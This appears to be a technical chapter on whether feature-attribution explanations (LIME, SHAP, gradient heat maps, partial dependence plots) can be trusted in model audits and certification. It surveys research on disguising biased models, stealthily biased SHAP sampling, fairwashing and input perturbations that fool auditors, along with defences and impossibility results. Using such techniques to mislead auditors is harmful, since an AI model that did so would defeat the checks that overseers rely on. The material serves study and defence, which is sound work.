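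Changing the explanation software's settings did not defeat the disguises. The LIME disguise worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed the size of the neighbourhood LIME uses around the input, and the SHAP disguise still worked when they changed the number of reference points. Changing the explanation method was more effective. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

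### What the disguise costs

With the LIME disguise, the model gave the biased answer in every held-out case. The SHAP disguise changed between 9% and 25% of the answers, because the model sometimes misclassified a real record as artificial and applied the innocent rule to it. An applicant who disguised an accurate but biased model this way would lose some accuracy, so a strict performance requirement makes the SHAP disguise harder to use.

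An auditor normally receives only the disguised model, so they can't detect the mismatch directly by comparing it with the original. But they can count the model's decisions by race. The original COMPAS classifier labels every African-American defendant high risk and nobody else, a gap of 100 percentage points. African-Americans make up 51.4% of the defendants, so if 9% of the answers flip, the gap is still about 82 points, whichever group the flips fall in. The disguise therefore works only if the auditor reads the explanations without checking the decisions.

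These were extreme classifiers, and a subtler bias would leave a smaller gap. An outcome gap also doesn't reveal its cause. A fire service that hires by strength will hire more men, and a model that predicts strength well will show a gap whether or not it uses the job candidate's sex. If the applicant for certification admits the gap and claims a legitimate reason for it, the auditor may have to go back to explanations.

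### Choosing the sample behind the SHAP scores

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, consider an auditor who has found a gap between two groups. The company says that acceptable features explain the gap. To check, the auditor calculates SHAP scores for the gap itself, using members of one group as the inputs and members of the other as the baseline. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a sample of records from each group.

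The company leaves the model unchanged and chooses which baseline records to send. In the loan model, the SHAP score for debt is −1 times the difference between the borrower's debt and the average debt in the baseline. If the baseline contains only people with debts similar to the borrower's, the score is close to 0. The auditor already has the model's outputs for every record and can test whether the sample's outputs look like a random draw from them, so the company has to choose a sample that will pass this test.

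Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks on four datasets, using samples of 200 records. The attacks cut the sensitive feature's score by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and on a bank's marketing data, and by about 50% on census incomes and on the communities data. The auditor's statistical tests, which had a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the attack discards any sampling method that the tests would catch at least 10% of the time. The informative finding is how large a reduction remained possible under that limit. The tests also compared only the model's outputs, not the records themselves. An auditor could prevent this attack by drawing the sample at random, but that requires access to the data, which the company in the scenario refuses. Laberge and colleagues mainly tested attacks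 on one sensitive feature at a time, and only against the common version of SHAP that replaces each feature without regard to the others.

### Explanations of a whole model

Some regulators already ask for explanations that cover a whole model. Guidance from the American insurance commissioners expects insurers that set prices with tree-based models to file plots of how each variable relates to the predicted outcome. Insurers often use partial dependence plots for this. To find the value of the plot at age 20, software writes "20" into every customer's record, leaves the other figures as they are, and averages the predictions:

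PD(20) = (1/n) · Σ f(20, the other features of customer i)

This also produces impossible customers, such as 20-year-olds who have held a licence for forty years. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) took a model of claims on about 100,000 French motor policies and altered its predictions for the impossible customers. The plots for the driver's age and the vehicle's value were then almost flat, as if neither mattered, while most predictions for real customers stayed the same.

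In that dataset the correlation between a driver's age and the age of the licence was 0.92, so customers with impossible combinations of the two were easy to recognise. The manipulation also worked with weak correlations. In a simulation with six features and a correlation of only 0.3 between each pair, the altered model kept about 92% of the original predictions, but the plot of a feature that mattered became roughly flat and the plot of a feature with no effect became a rising line. The experiment assumes that the regulator cannot read the insurer's code, which is common in insurance, but an aviation certifier is in a stronger position.

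A developer can also explain a whole model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs, such as a short list of if-then rules. Many different lists may agree with the model almost equally often, and some of them are fairer than the model. *Fairwashing* (2019) named the practice of choosing a fair-looking list to rationalise an unfair model, and demonstrated on real data that it works for both whole models and single decisions. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2021) found that a list chosen to justify decisions about one group of people also justified later decisions about others. The lists also carried over to other models, and they conclude that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice.

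One proposal is to measure how much unfairness varies among all the summaries that match a model closely. Asking an applicant for this measurement seems more useful than asking for the summary itself. If the closest-matching summaries range from fair to very unfair, one fair-looking summary is almost no evidence about the model.

### Altered weights

The model's off-distribution behaviour also affects gradient heat maps, even though they do not require altered copies of the image. Real photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixels, and the gradient includes slopes in directions that lead away from anything a camera would record.

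*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from differential geometry to show that, if real data lie on a surface inside a larger space, a developer can keep every output on those data and still choose a large part of the gradient. The model's outputs on the surface determine its slopes along the surface but not the slopes perpendicular to it. The lender's customers all lie on such a surface, the line where debt is a third of income. Both formulas have the same slope along that line, but their full gradients are (2, −1) and (0, 5).

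*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) reports that changing an image classifier's trained weights made its GradCAM maps highlight a different part of the image. The classifier's accuracy held steady, both on ordinary images and on images designed to make it err. A certifier who compared its accuracy before and after would not detect the change.

### Altered inputs

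Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly, without changing the network. They changed each pixel by at most 8 units, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. The pictures looked the same to a viewer and the network gave them the same labels, but the saliency maps changed a great deal. In one case, the highlighted area moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

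The size of the effect follows from the shape of the network's output. If an input x changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by approximately

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ H·δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the output curves. For a linear model H is zero and the gradient map can't move. A deep network bends in many places, and tiny changes to many thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient.

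As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues also added random noise of the same size as their deliberate changes. The noise alone left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after, although the overall shape of the map changed little. The deliberate changes altered the maps far more. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate of the methods they compared.

They note that both maps are correct, because each shows the slopes at its own input and the two inputs differ slightly. The fragility comes from the network. A certifier can therefore learn little from one test image's map about the next image's map, even when both are faithful.

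In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made a barely visible change to a photograph. The change turned the explanation into an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated", but the network's output stayed approximately constant.

Explanations of audio models have the same weakness. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) took 100 recordings from a collection used to train detectors of machine-generated songs and added noise quiet enough that the music should mask it. The GradCAM and LRP maps of three detectors spread out or shifted while the predicted labels stayed the same. Software that estimates perceived quality rated the median recording between 4.15 and 4.89 on a scale of 1 to 5. The paper reports no listening test, and it ranks the detectors by how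 far their maps moved without giving the distances, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. Dense rock and electronic tracks were the easiest to manipulate, and sparse classical and acoustic recordings were the hardest, probably because quiet passages leave less room to hide noise.

An applicant could alter test images so that their heat maps look good. After approval, outsiders could alter inputs to mislead a pilot or accident investigator who relies on the heat map, even when the system gives the right answer.

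### Defences

Defences against altered inputs aim to reduce the network's curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much an explanation can change and proposed ways to make explanations more robust. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested training methods that limit a network's non-linearity. These defences help an honest applicant whose system faces hostile outsiders, but they do little against a hostile applicant, who controls the training.

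LIME holds up until the model becomes good at recognising artificial inputs and then fails abruptly, while SHAP degrades gradually. Chauhan and colleagues tried to exploit this difference with SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. In their COMPAS experiments, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the recogniser's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined more gently than LIME's. They concede that they tested it only against attacks built for LIME or for SHAP, and that nobody has yet built one for the combination. For certification, a test against such a combined attack matters most, because an applicant who knows the certifier's method will prepare for it.

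Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores also looks like a poor choice. The justification rests partly on the claim that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, which is not true in general, as the loan model's scores of 6 and −1 show. The product of two negative scores is positive, so it loses the direction of the effect. If either method returns 0 for race, as LIME did for the defendant described above, the product is 0 however large the other score is. An auditor would learn more by comparing the two sets of scores and asking why they differ, though they can also differ for honest models.

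Xin and colleagues suggest adding a separate curve for each person to the average curve in a partial dependence plot. On the COMPAS data, the individual curves exposed the manipulation of the age plot, but only when all of them were visible. Showing only the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less, and Xin and colleagues think a more careful attack might hide the remaining signs too. They advise regulators not to use partial dependence plots to establish that a model doesn't discriminate. Huang and Hooker, writing for business readers, recommend examining the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers, such as age bands, and treating plots as "signals, not proof".

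Much of the manipulation relies on off-distribution inputs, so an obvious remedy is to use only realistic ones. One version of SHAP does this by averaging over the values found among real customers who match on the remaining features. For gradients, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* proposes discarding the part of the gradient that points away from the data. The table shows the results of applying both methods to the lender's two formulas for the customer with income 6 and debt 2. The reference customer, with income 3 and debt 1, stands for the average.

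| Explanation (income, debt) | Lender uses 2·income − debt | Lender uses 5·debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (0, 5) |
| SHAP | (6, −1) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient, realistic directions only | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| SHAP, realistic inputs only | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |

With this remedy, the lender can no longer change the explanation without changing some customer's score, because both formulas now get the same explanation. That explanation gives debt a positive value even for the original formula, in which owing more lowers the customer's score. Xin and colleagues describe the same problem in plots that average only over realistic customers, where a feature with no effect can appear to matter because it is correlated with one that does. These methods also need a good account of which inputs are realistic, which is easy to give for two columns of a loan file but hard for photographs.

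A certifier who wants to know whether a detector relies on the runway faces the same choice. Suppose that approach lights appear beside every runway in the real images. A method that uses only realistic images will split the attribution between the runway and the lights, whichever of them the detector uses. Removing the lights from an image could separate the two, but the detector will not meet such images in use, so the applicant can make it respond to them in any way without reducing its performance in use.

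## Do different attribution methods give the same answer?

Attribution methods often disagree, even when nobody has manipulated the explanations. For the same prediction, two methods can rank different features first or give the same feature opposite signs. An earlier workshop paper had compared several methods using one rank correlation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, were the first to measure the disagreement systematically, and they also asked practitioners what they do when explanations conflict.

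### What counts as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods at work. Twenty-two (88%) almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

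One data scientist described explanations of the same loan denial from two different methods. In one, a past bankruptcy counted towards denial, and in the other it counted against denial. The data scientist thought the prediction could be trusted only under the first explanation, so whether the model looked sound depended on the method.

Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them look only at the k features with the largest scores, ignoring sign. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of those features that two explanations A and B have in common:

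feature agreement = |top-k(A) ∩ top-k(B)| / k

Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations. Rank agreement counts it only if it has the same position in both, and signed rank agreement requires the same sign and position. The last two measures, Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, apply to any set of features the user cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

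Here are two invented explanations of one defendant's risk score.

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 0.40 | 6 |
| Age | −0.30 | 3 |
| Time in jail | 0.20 | 1 |
| Type of charge | 0.10 | 4 |
| Sex | 0.05 | −2 |

With k = 3, the top features are prior offences, age and time in jail for method A, and prior offences, type of charge and age for method B. They share two of three, so feature agreement is 0.67. Age has opposite signs, so sign agreement is 0.33. Only prior offences has the same position in both, so rank agreement is also 0.33. Over all five features, the rank correlation is 0.5, and seven of the ten pairs are in the same order. Reporting only the pairwise figure would make the two explanations look fairly similar.

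### What the measurements found

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that estimates its scores by regression), the gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used the COMPAS and German loan records, news articles, and photographs. They report eight models in the abstract but list six types in the set-up: logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees, and three kinds of neural network. They increased the number of samples each method drew until its scores stabilized, so sampling noise probably explains little of their results.

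On COMPAS, which had seven features in their version, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. Much of that gap is expected by chance. Two random rankings of seven features share about 3.6 of their top five on average, a feature agreement of 0.71, and put half of all pairs in the same order, while their rank agreement averages only 0.14. Rank correlation is easier to interpret because it averages zero for random rankings. It was negative for some defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods.

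The news classifier sorted sentences by topic, and each word was a feature. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement, which counts only words in the same position on both lists, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Such a low score overstates the disagreement, because the measure is very strict. If method B puts one new word first and otherwise keeps method A's order, every other word moves down a place and rank agreement falls to 0, even though ten of the eleven words are the same. Feature agreement, the share of top words that two lists have in common, was 0.61 between the gradient and Gradient×Input, against about 0.25 by chance. The methods overlapped, but a reviewer could not have used one method's list to predict the next one's.

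The contrast was sharpest on photographs, where LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring regions of a picture, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, on the same network, had a correlation of 0.001 when scoring pixels. The regions were outlines from an annotated collection, and a photograph usually has only a few. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch regions on and off and fit a regression to the results, so they had little room to differ. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the amount of disagreement depends on how finely the image is divided. Their experiment can't separate that effect from the choice of methods, since they never ran the same pair on both regions and pixels.

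Across models, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. This was true even for logistic regression, whose few weights anyone can read, so model complexity can't be the only cause. Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network.

### How practitioners settle a conflict

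Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study. They give the number of participants as 24 in their introduction and as 25 (13 academics and 12 people from industry) in their description of the design. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions, and in 68% of responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to an appendix, the researchers chose the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best for each pair of methods, so a typical defendant would probably have produced more disagreement. In the main text, however, they describe the examples as covering various levels of agreement.

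Participants who saw a conflict then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that included it, and Gradient×Input in 7.0% of those that included it. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. A further 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition favours the plausible explanation over the faithful one, which is the confusion Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. It also makes faults harder to find, because explanations that reveal them usually look odd. One participant noticed that Gradient×Input gave weight only to age and race and thought this might be a sign of biased data, a possibility that a reviewer who trusted only KernelSHAP might have missed.

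Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking the method with the best-documented software. Another 36% had no way to resolve the conflicts, and 14% proposed measuring faithfulness. The abstract's figure of 86% of responses showing arbitrary rules or no answer seems to come from adding the first two groups, so it describes about 12 people.

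### Whether the methods ought to agree

One reply is that methods that measure different quantities should give different scores. The gradient and SHAP did so for the lender's two-feature model earlier, and both were correct. Koenen and Wright (2024) argue this in detail in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS and put most of it down to baselines.

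As the loan model showed, changing the baseline changes a feature's score. If the feature contributes additively to the output, everyone's score for it shifts by the same constant, so the old and new scores correlate perfectly across people. But for one person, the feature may rank first among the features under one baseline and last under the other, so rank-based measures can show severe disagreement.

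Koenen and Wright then trained networks on artificial data with 12 features whose true effects they knew, repeating this 200 times. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with the true effects across 1,000 test cases, which ignores constant shifts and changes of scale. Integrated Gradients with the average as its baseline, and fast versions of SHAP for neural networks, correlated strongly with the true effects. The gradient's correlation was around zero for continuous features. In a separate test where ten of 20 features mattered, the gradient was among the best methods at identifying those ten when effects were linear. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a feature at all could therefore do better with a method that fails to explain individual predictions.

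Differences in baseline did not explain all of the disagreement. Gradient×Input became less accurate when effects were non-linear, which is an error because the method was meant to measure those effects. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their data had no correlations or interactions between features and that they tested only fully connected networks. Real loan files have both correlations and interactions, and correlation alone can make ordinary SHAP differ from the version that uses only realistic inputs.

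Sarpong and Commey state the principle that comparing two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline and the other choices that define an attribution. They write, "Disagreement under different choices reflects the choices, not the model." An auditor should therefore rerun both methods with the same reference data before interpreting a conflict. They also want every published attribution to report these choices, and offer a ten-item checklist.

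The principle goes slightly too far. One of their own examples is the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), evaluated at x = 1 from a baseline of 0. The gradient there is 0.034, but Integrated Gradients gives 0.993. The scores differ because the model's output rises steeply and then levels off. If the function were a straight line, they would be equal. Disagreement can therefore be useful to someone who knows what each method measures, but it mostly confuses someone who has only two ranked lists.

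### Correlated features and retrained models

Even when all these choices are shared, retraining may change the model and therefore the ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim to prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. Their result covers rankings for a whole model, such as by the average size of each feature's SHAP score, across models trained from different random starting points. It does not cover two methods that disagree on one prediction.

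The three properties have narrower meanings than the words suggest:

- A ranking is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution score in the model. Whether the scores themselves correctly report what the model computes is a separate matter.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model in the class.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

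The proof takes four lines. Suppose training can produce one model in which j scores higher than k and another in which k scores higher than j. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking keeps that order for the second model, where it contradicts the scores. Caraker and colleagues checked the derivation with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

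The derivation is sound, but Lean cannot check whether its premise is true of a particular system. The premise, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, is that for every pair of correlated features there are models that rank the two in opposite orders. They argue that correlation makes this inevitable. Their argument relies on the two features being interchangeable, so that swapping them leaves the data and training procedure essentially unchanged, and on exact ties having zero probability. They describe their reasoning about ties as informal.

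Correlation between features does not by itself make their ranking unstable. Suppose an outcome is three times the first feature plus the second, on the same scale, and the two have a correlation of 0.3. With plenty of data, every linear model fitted to them will rank the first feature higher, so one ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The theorem matters when features are near-duplicates, such as the perimeter and the area of the same cell nucleus in a well-known breast-cancer dataset. Caraker and colleagues report that the order of a pair in that dataset flipped between retrained models about 48% of the time. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and think the true share is probably higher because their test often misses instability.

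The proposed remedy is to train perhaps 25 models, average their SHAP scores and report a tie where two features can't be separated. On artificial data this reduced ranking flips from between 16% and 19% to under 4%. It suits a scientist who wants to know what the data support. But a certifier approves one network with frozen weights, and an average over 24 others describes the training procedure more than it describes that network. A single frozen model can still have a faithful and complete ranking, but that ranking may change at the next update. An applicant who dislikes the order of two near-duplicate features can also get the other order by retraining twice, on average.

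### Why agreement is weak evidence too

If disagreement is hard to interpret, a certifier might ask for several methods and accept only what they all report. How much this adds depends on how independent the methods are. SmoothGrad's scores add evidence to the gradient's only if they are more probable for a good model than for a bad one with the same gradient scores. Usually SmoothGrad repeats the gradient's scores whether the model is good or bad. Koenen and Wright point out that Gradient×Input and the basic version of LRP give identical results for ReLU networks, so submitting both adds no evidence.

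Developers can also train a model to produce agreement. The usual training procedure minimises prediction error. To this a developer can add a penalty that grows as the scores from two methods diverge:

loss = prediction error + λ · (disagreement between the two methods)

The constant λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for agreement. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model closer to linear, because the gradient is then nearly the same everywhere and averaging it over noisy copies changes little. This may be a benefit, since a more nearly linear model is easier to explain. But the penalty doesn't measure whether the model relies on the right features. A runway detector that relies on approach lights could produce two heat maps that agree perfectly, both highlighting the lights. If its developer has also altered it in the ways described earlier, both maps could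 highlight the runway instead.

Agreement between attribution methods is stronger evidence when the methods fail in different ways, as LIME and SHAP did in the experiments by Slack and colleagues. This does not hold if the applicant knows that the certifier will run both methods.

### Who chooses the method

In the cases so far, the applicant had to build or train something unusual to mislead the certifier. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that ordinary discretion is enough. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, where the explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests. Their main example is a bank explaining a refused loan. Certification lies somewhere between the two. A manufacturer wants its aircraft to be safe, but it also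 wants approval, and it decides which evidence to file.

Bordt and colleagues identify four things that the supplier of an explanation can choose, and they tested three of them with small experiments.

One study used four methods to explain an income model's prediction for one person. Exact SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 features, while a method that searches for small changes that would reverse the decision gave its largest score to the ninth.

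LIME's scores depend on how wide a neighbourhood it samples and how many perturbed copies of the input it draws. Researchers have found principled defaults for some of these settings, but many values remain defensible.

On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions and performed about equally well, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On a breast-cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

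SHAP scores can depend heavily on the choice of reference data. In an artificial example with two groups of people, the scores for one member of the first group gave nearly all the credit to one feature when only that group was the reference, and to the other feature when the whole dataset was. Laberge and colleagues needed a secretly biased sample to get this kind of effect, but both reference sets in this example are easy to defend in public.

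These comparisons mix different quantities, and readers who know the methods will object to that. Bordt and colleagues answer that this is their point, because the applicant decides which quantity the certifier sees. They also argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so there is no correct explanation that could settle a dispute. This is compatible with Sarpong and Commey's view that each fully specified attribution has one right value, because the mathematics doesn't determine which specification to use.

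The experiments are evidence, from a few examples on small datasets, that explanations can change with these choices. They don't measure how often an applicant could find a flattering explanation for a bad model. A calculation with invented numbers suggests why even moderate freedom to choose is a problem. Suppose that any one combination of method and settings gives a reassuring explanation for 90% of good models and 20% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If the applicant tries n combinations and files the best one, and the results are independent, the probability that a bad model yields at least one reassuring explanation is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

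| Combinations tried | Good model looks reassuring | Bad model looks reassuring | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 |

Real methods overlap, so the ratio would fall more slowly than this. But a certifier who receives one explanation without knowing how many the applicant tried can't tell which row applies.

The certifier could fix the method, settings and reference data before the applicant computes anything. That removes much of the applicant's discretion, but the applicant still chooses the model. Many networks will meet the same accuracy requirement, and the applicant can train several and submit the one with the best-looking heat maps. Bordt and colleagues note that code review might catch a deliberate attack on an explanation method, but a reviewer would struggle to object to one reasonable architecture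 over another. A team that prefers models with sensible-looking explanations makes the same selection, even without intending to mislead.

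## What can be inferred about a model from an attribution score?

Suppose the certifier fixed the method, settings and reference data in advance, so nobody picked them to get a flattering explanation. Suppose also that the software calculated the scores exactly and the model is an ordinary trained network. The certifier wants to use a score to infer how the system behaves, for example that a small increase in one feature raises the output, or that a runway detector ignores the approach lights. Two groups of researchers have proved theorems about when such inferences are justified. Their results are largely negative and depend on which models the certifier must treat as possible.

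### Reading a score as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat the person who reads an attribution as someone running a hypothesis test. The reader has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near one input, looks at the scores, and answers. Two numbers describe how good the reader's rule is:

sensitivity = the lowest probability of answering "yes", over all models that have the behaviour

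specificity = the lowest probability of answering "no", over all models that lack it

A perfect rule has 1 for both. A reader who ignores the scores and says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and any other way of guessing also gives two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem says that for any attribution method that is complete and linear, and for any rule for reading its scores,

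specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule does better than guessing.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two models. Both methods also give 0 to any feature the model ignores.

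These properties leave no freedom at all for an additive model, which is a sum of functions that each use one feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

By linearity, each function can be scored separately. The function f₁ ignores every feature except the first, so the others get 0 from it, and completeness then gives its whole contribution to the first feature. The score for feature i must therefore be

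φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − (average of fᵢ over the baseline)

This formula uses the function's value at the input and its values at the baseline, and nothing in between.

### An example with one feature

The table gives the attribution score for five models, each with a single feature z. The input is z = 0, and the baseline is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The reader wants to know whether raising z a little raises the output.

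| Model | Near z = 0 | Output at −1 | Output at 1 | Score at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = z | rises | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| f = −z | falls | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| f = 0 | flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f = z up to 0.5, then climbs to 5 | rises | −1 | 5 | −2 |
| f = −z up to 0.5, then climbs to 3 | falls | 1 | 3 | −2 |

A score of 0 is compatible with a model whose output rises with the feature, one whose output falls, and one that ignores the feature. The fourth model has a score of −2 even though raising the feature raises its output everywhere, so a negative score does not show that the feature pushes the output down. The score is still correct, because the output at z = 0 is 2 below the average over the baseline.

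The proof of the theorem generalises the last two rows. It starts with any model that has the behaviour in question and a second model that lacks it. It then changes the second model's outputs at the baseline values, leaving the model unchanged near the input, until the two scores match. Because the scores are identical, the reader says "yes" with the same probability p for both models. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1.

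This construction assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with freely chosen outputs further away, a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily satisfy. It also assumes that the baseline extends beyond the region the question is about. If the reader asks about changes of up to 0.5 and the only baseline is z = −0.2, the score is f(0) − f(−0.2), which shows whether the output is higher at 0 than at −0.2, but the reader could learn that by running the model twice.

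The theorem covers several questions that a certifier might ask, including whether changing a feature would alter a decision and whether the model depends on a feature it should ignore. In the first and third rows of the table, a model that uses the feature and one that ignores it both get 0. Low scores over the approach lights therefore don't prove that a runway detector ignores them.

### What the theorem leaves open

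The gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient correctly answers questions about very small changes. In the example, it is 1 for the fourth model and −1 for the fifth. How small the changes must be depends on how far from the input the model bends, which the gradient does not measure. Also, many certification questions are about large changes, such as switching off the approach lights, which alters thousands of pixels by a lot.

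*Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method for large models that gives up completeness and linearity because of this theorem. Its scores for the words of a text do not have to add up to a prediction. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the method, but this doesn't show that the scores support inferences about the model, since the theorem wouldn't apply to a method that returned random numbers either.

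The theorem is strong but limited because it defines sensitivity and specificity by the single worst model in the set. A rule that was right for all but one model in a million could still have a sensitivity or specificity of zero. A certifier would also want to know how often an attribution score is misleading about more typical models.

In a made-up family of models, the score and the slope at the input often have opposite signs, even though the models aren't designed to produce this. Let f = a·z + b·z², where a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on 0. The input is 0 and the baseline is −1. The slope at the input is a, but the score is f(0) − f(−1) = a − b. These have opposite signs when b has the same sign as a and is further from zero, which happens exactly a quarter of the time. A positive score is therefore three times as probable from a model that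 rises at the input as from one that falls. This is weak evidence that the model rises, and it multiplies the odds by 3 only if the applicant's model came from such a family.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, rather than inferring the answer from attribution scores. An auditor would then need to know how many runs are enough.

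### When an explanation rules anything out

Bilodeau and colleagues start from a particular question about the model, whereas Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation gives its reader any information beyond the prediction. Their framework also covers explanations that are not scores, and it does not assume that anyone is cheating.

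The reader starts with the set of models they consider possible, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. They learn the model's output for one input and discard every model that gives a different output there, which leaves a set called "predict". They then receive the explanation and discard every model for which it would be wrong, which leaves a set called "explain". An explanation is non-trivial if it eliminates at least one model from "predict", and informative if "explain" is a less complex set than "predict".

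They measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit random labels. Draw n inputs at random, give each a label σ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the model in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The average quality of the best match, over many draws, is the set's Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

A set of models with outputs between −1 and 1 has a complexity of 1 if it can reproduce any labelling and 0 if it contains only one model.

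If the reader knows that the lender's model is linear, the output and the gradient (2, −1) leave exactly one possible model, so the gradient is as informative as it could be. An explanation that doesn't depend on the model rules out no models beyond those the output already rules out. An explanation that merely repeats the output is useless for the same reason, even though it is perfectly faithful.

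The gradient of a decision tree falls between these cases because it is non-trivial but not informative. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single features and returns a fixed output for each combination of answers. Its output is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is nearly always 0. Learning that the gradient is 0 at an input eliminates only the few trees that have a boundary exactly there, and the remaining trees can fit random labels just as well as before.

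### Which explanations fail on which models

Günther and colleagues proved results for the gradient, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income at least 3 and debt below 2", together with the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same label as the input being explained. A counterfactual is another input, usually a nearby one, that gets a different label.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
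|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function; any polynomial; a straight line with tiny wiggles | gradients are limited in size and change slowly; or the polynomial has limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth; a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | the tree has limited depth; or the rule has no exceptions |
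| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth; any continuous function | the tree has limited depth; or no closer input gets a different label |

Adding 0.01·sin(10,000·z) to a straight line never moves the output by more than 0.01, but it can change the slope by up to 100 in either direction, so the gradient at one point gives no information about the underlying line. This seems almost obvious for a method that uses a single point, but the result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP uses outputs from across the range of possible inputs.

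For the borrower with income 3 and debt 1, SHAP uses the model's average output and its outputs for real or invented borrowers who have an income of 3 or a debt of 1. A sufficiently deep tree can put each of a thousand other borrowers in a tiny box of their own and assign them any outputs, without changing any output that SHAP uses for this borrower. The boxes barely affect the average, and an adjustment elsewhere can cancel that effect. SHAP's scores for this borrower are therefore the same whatever outputs the thousand others receive.

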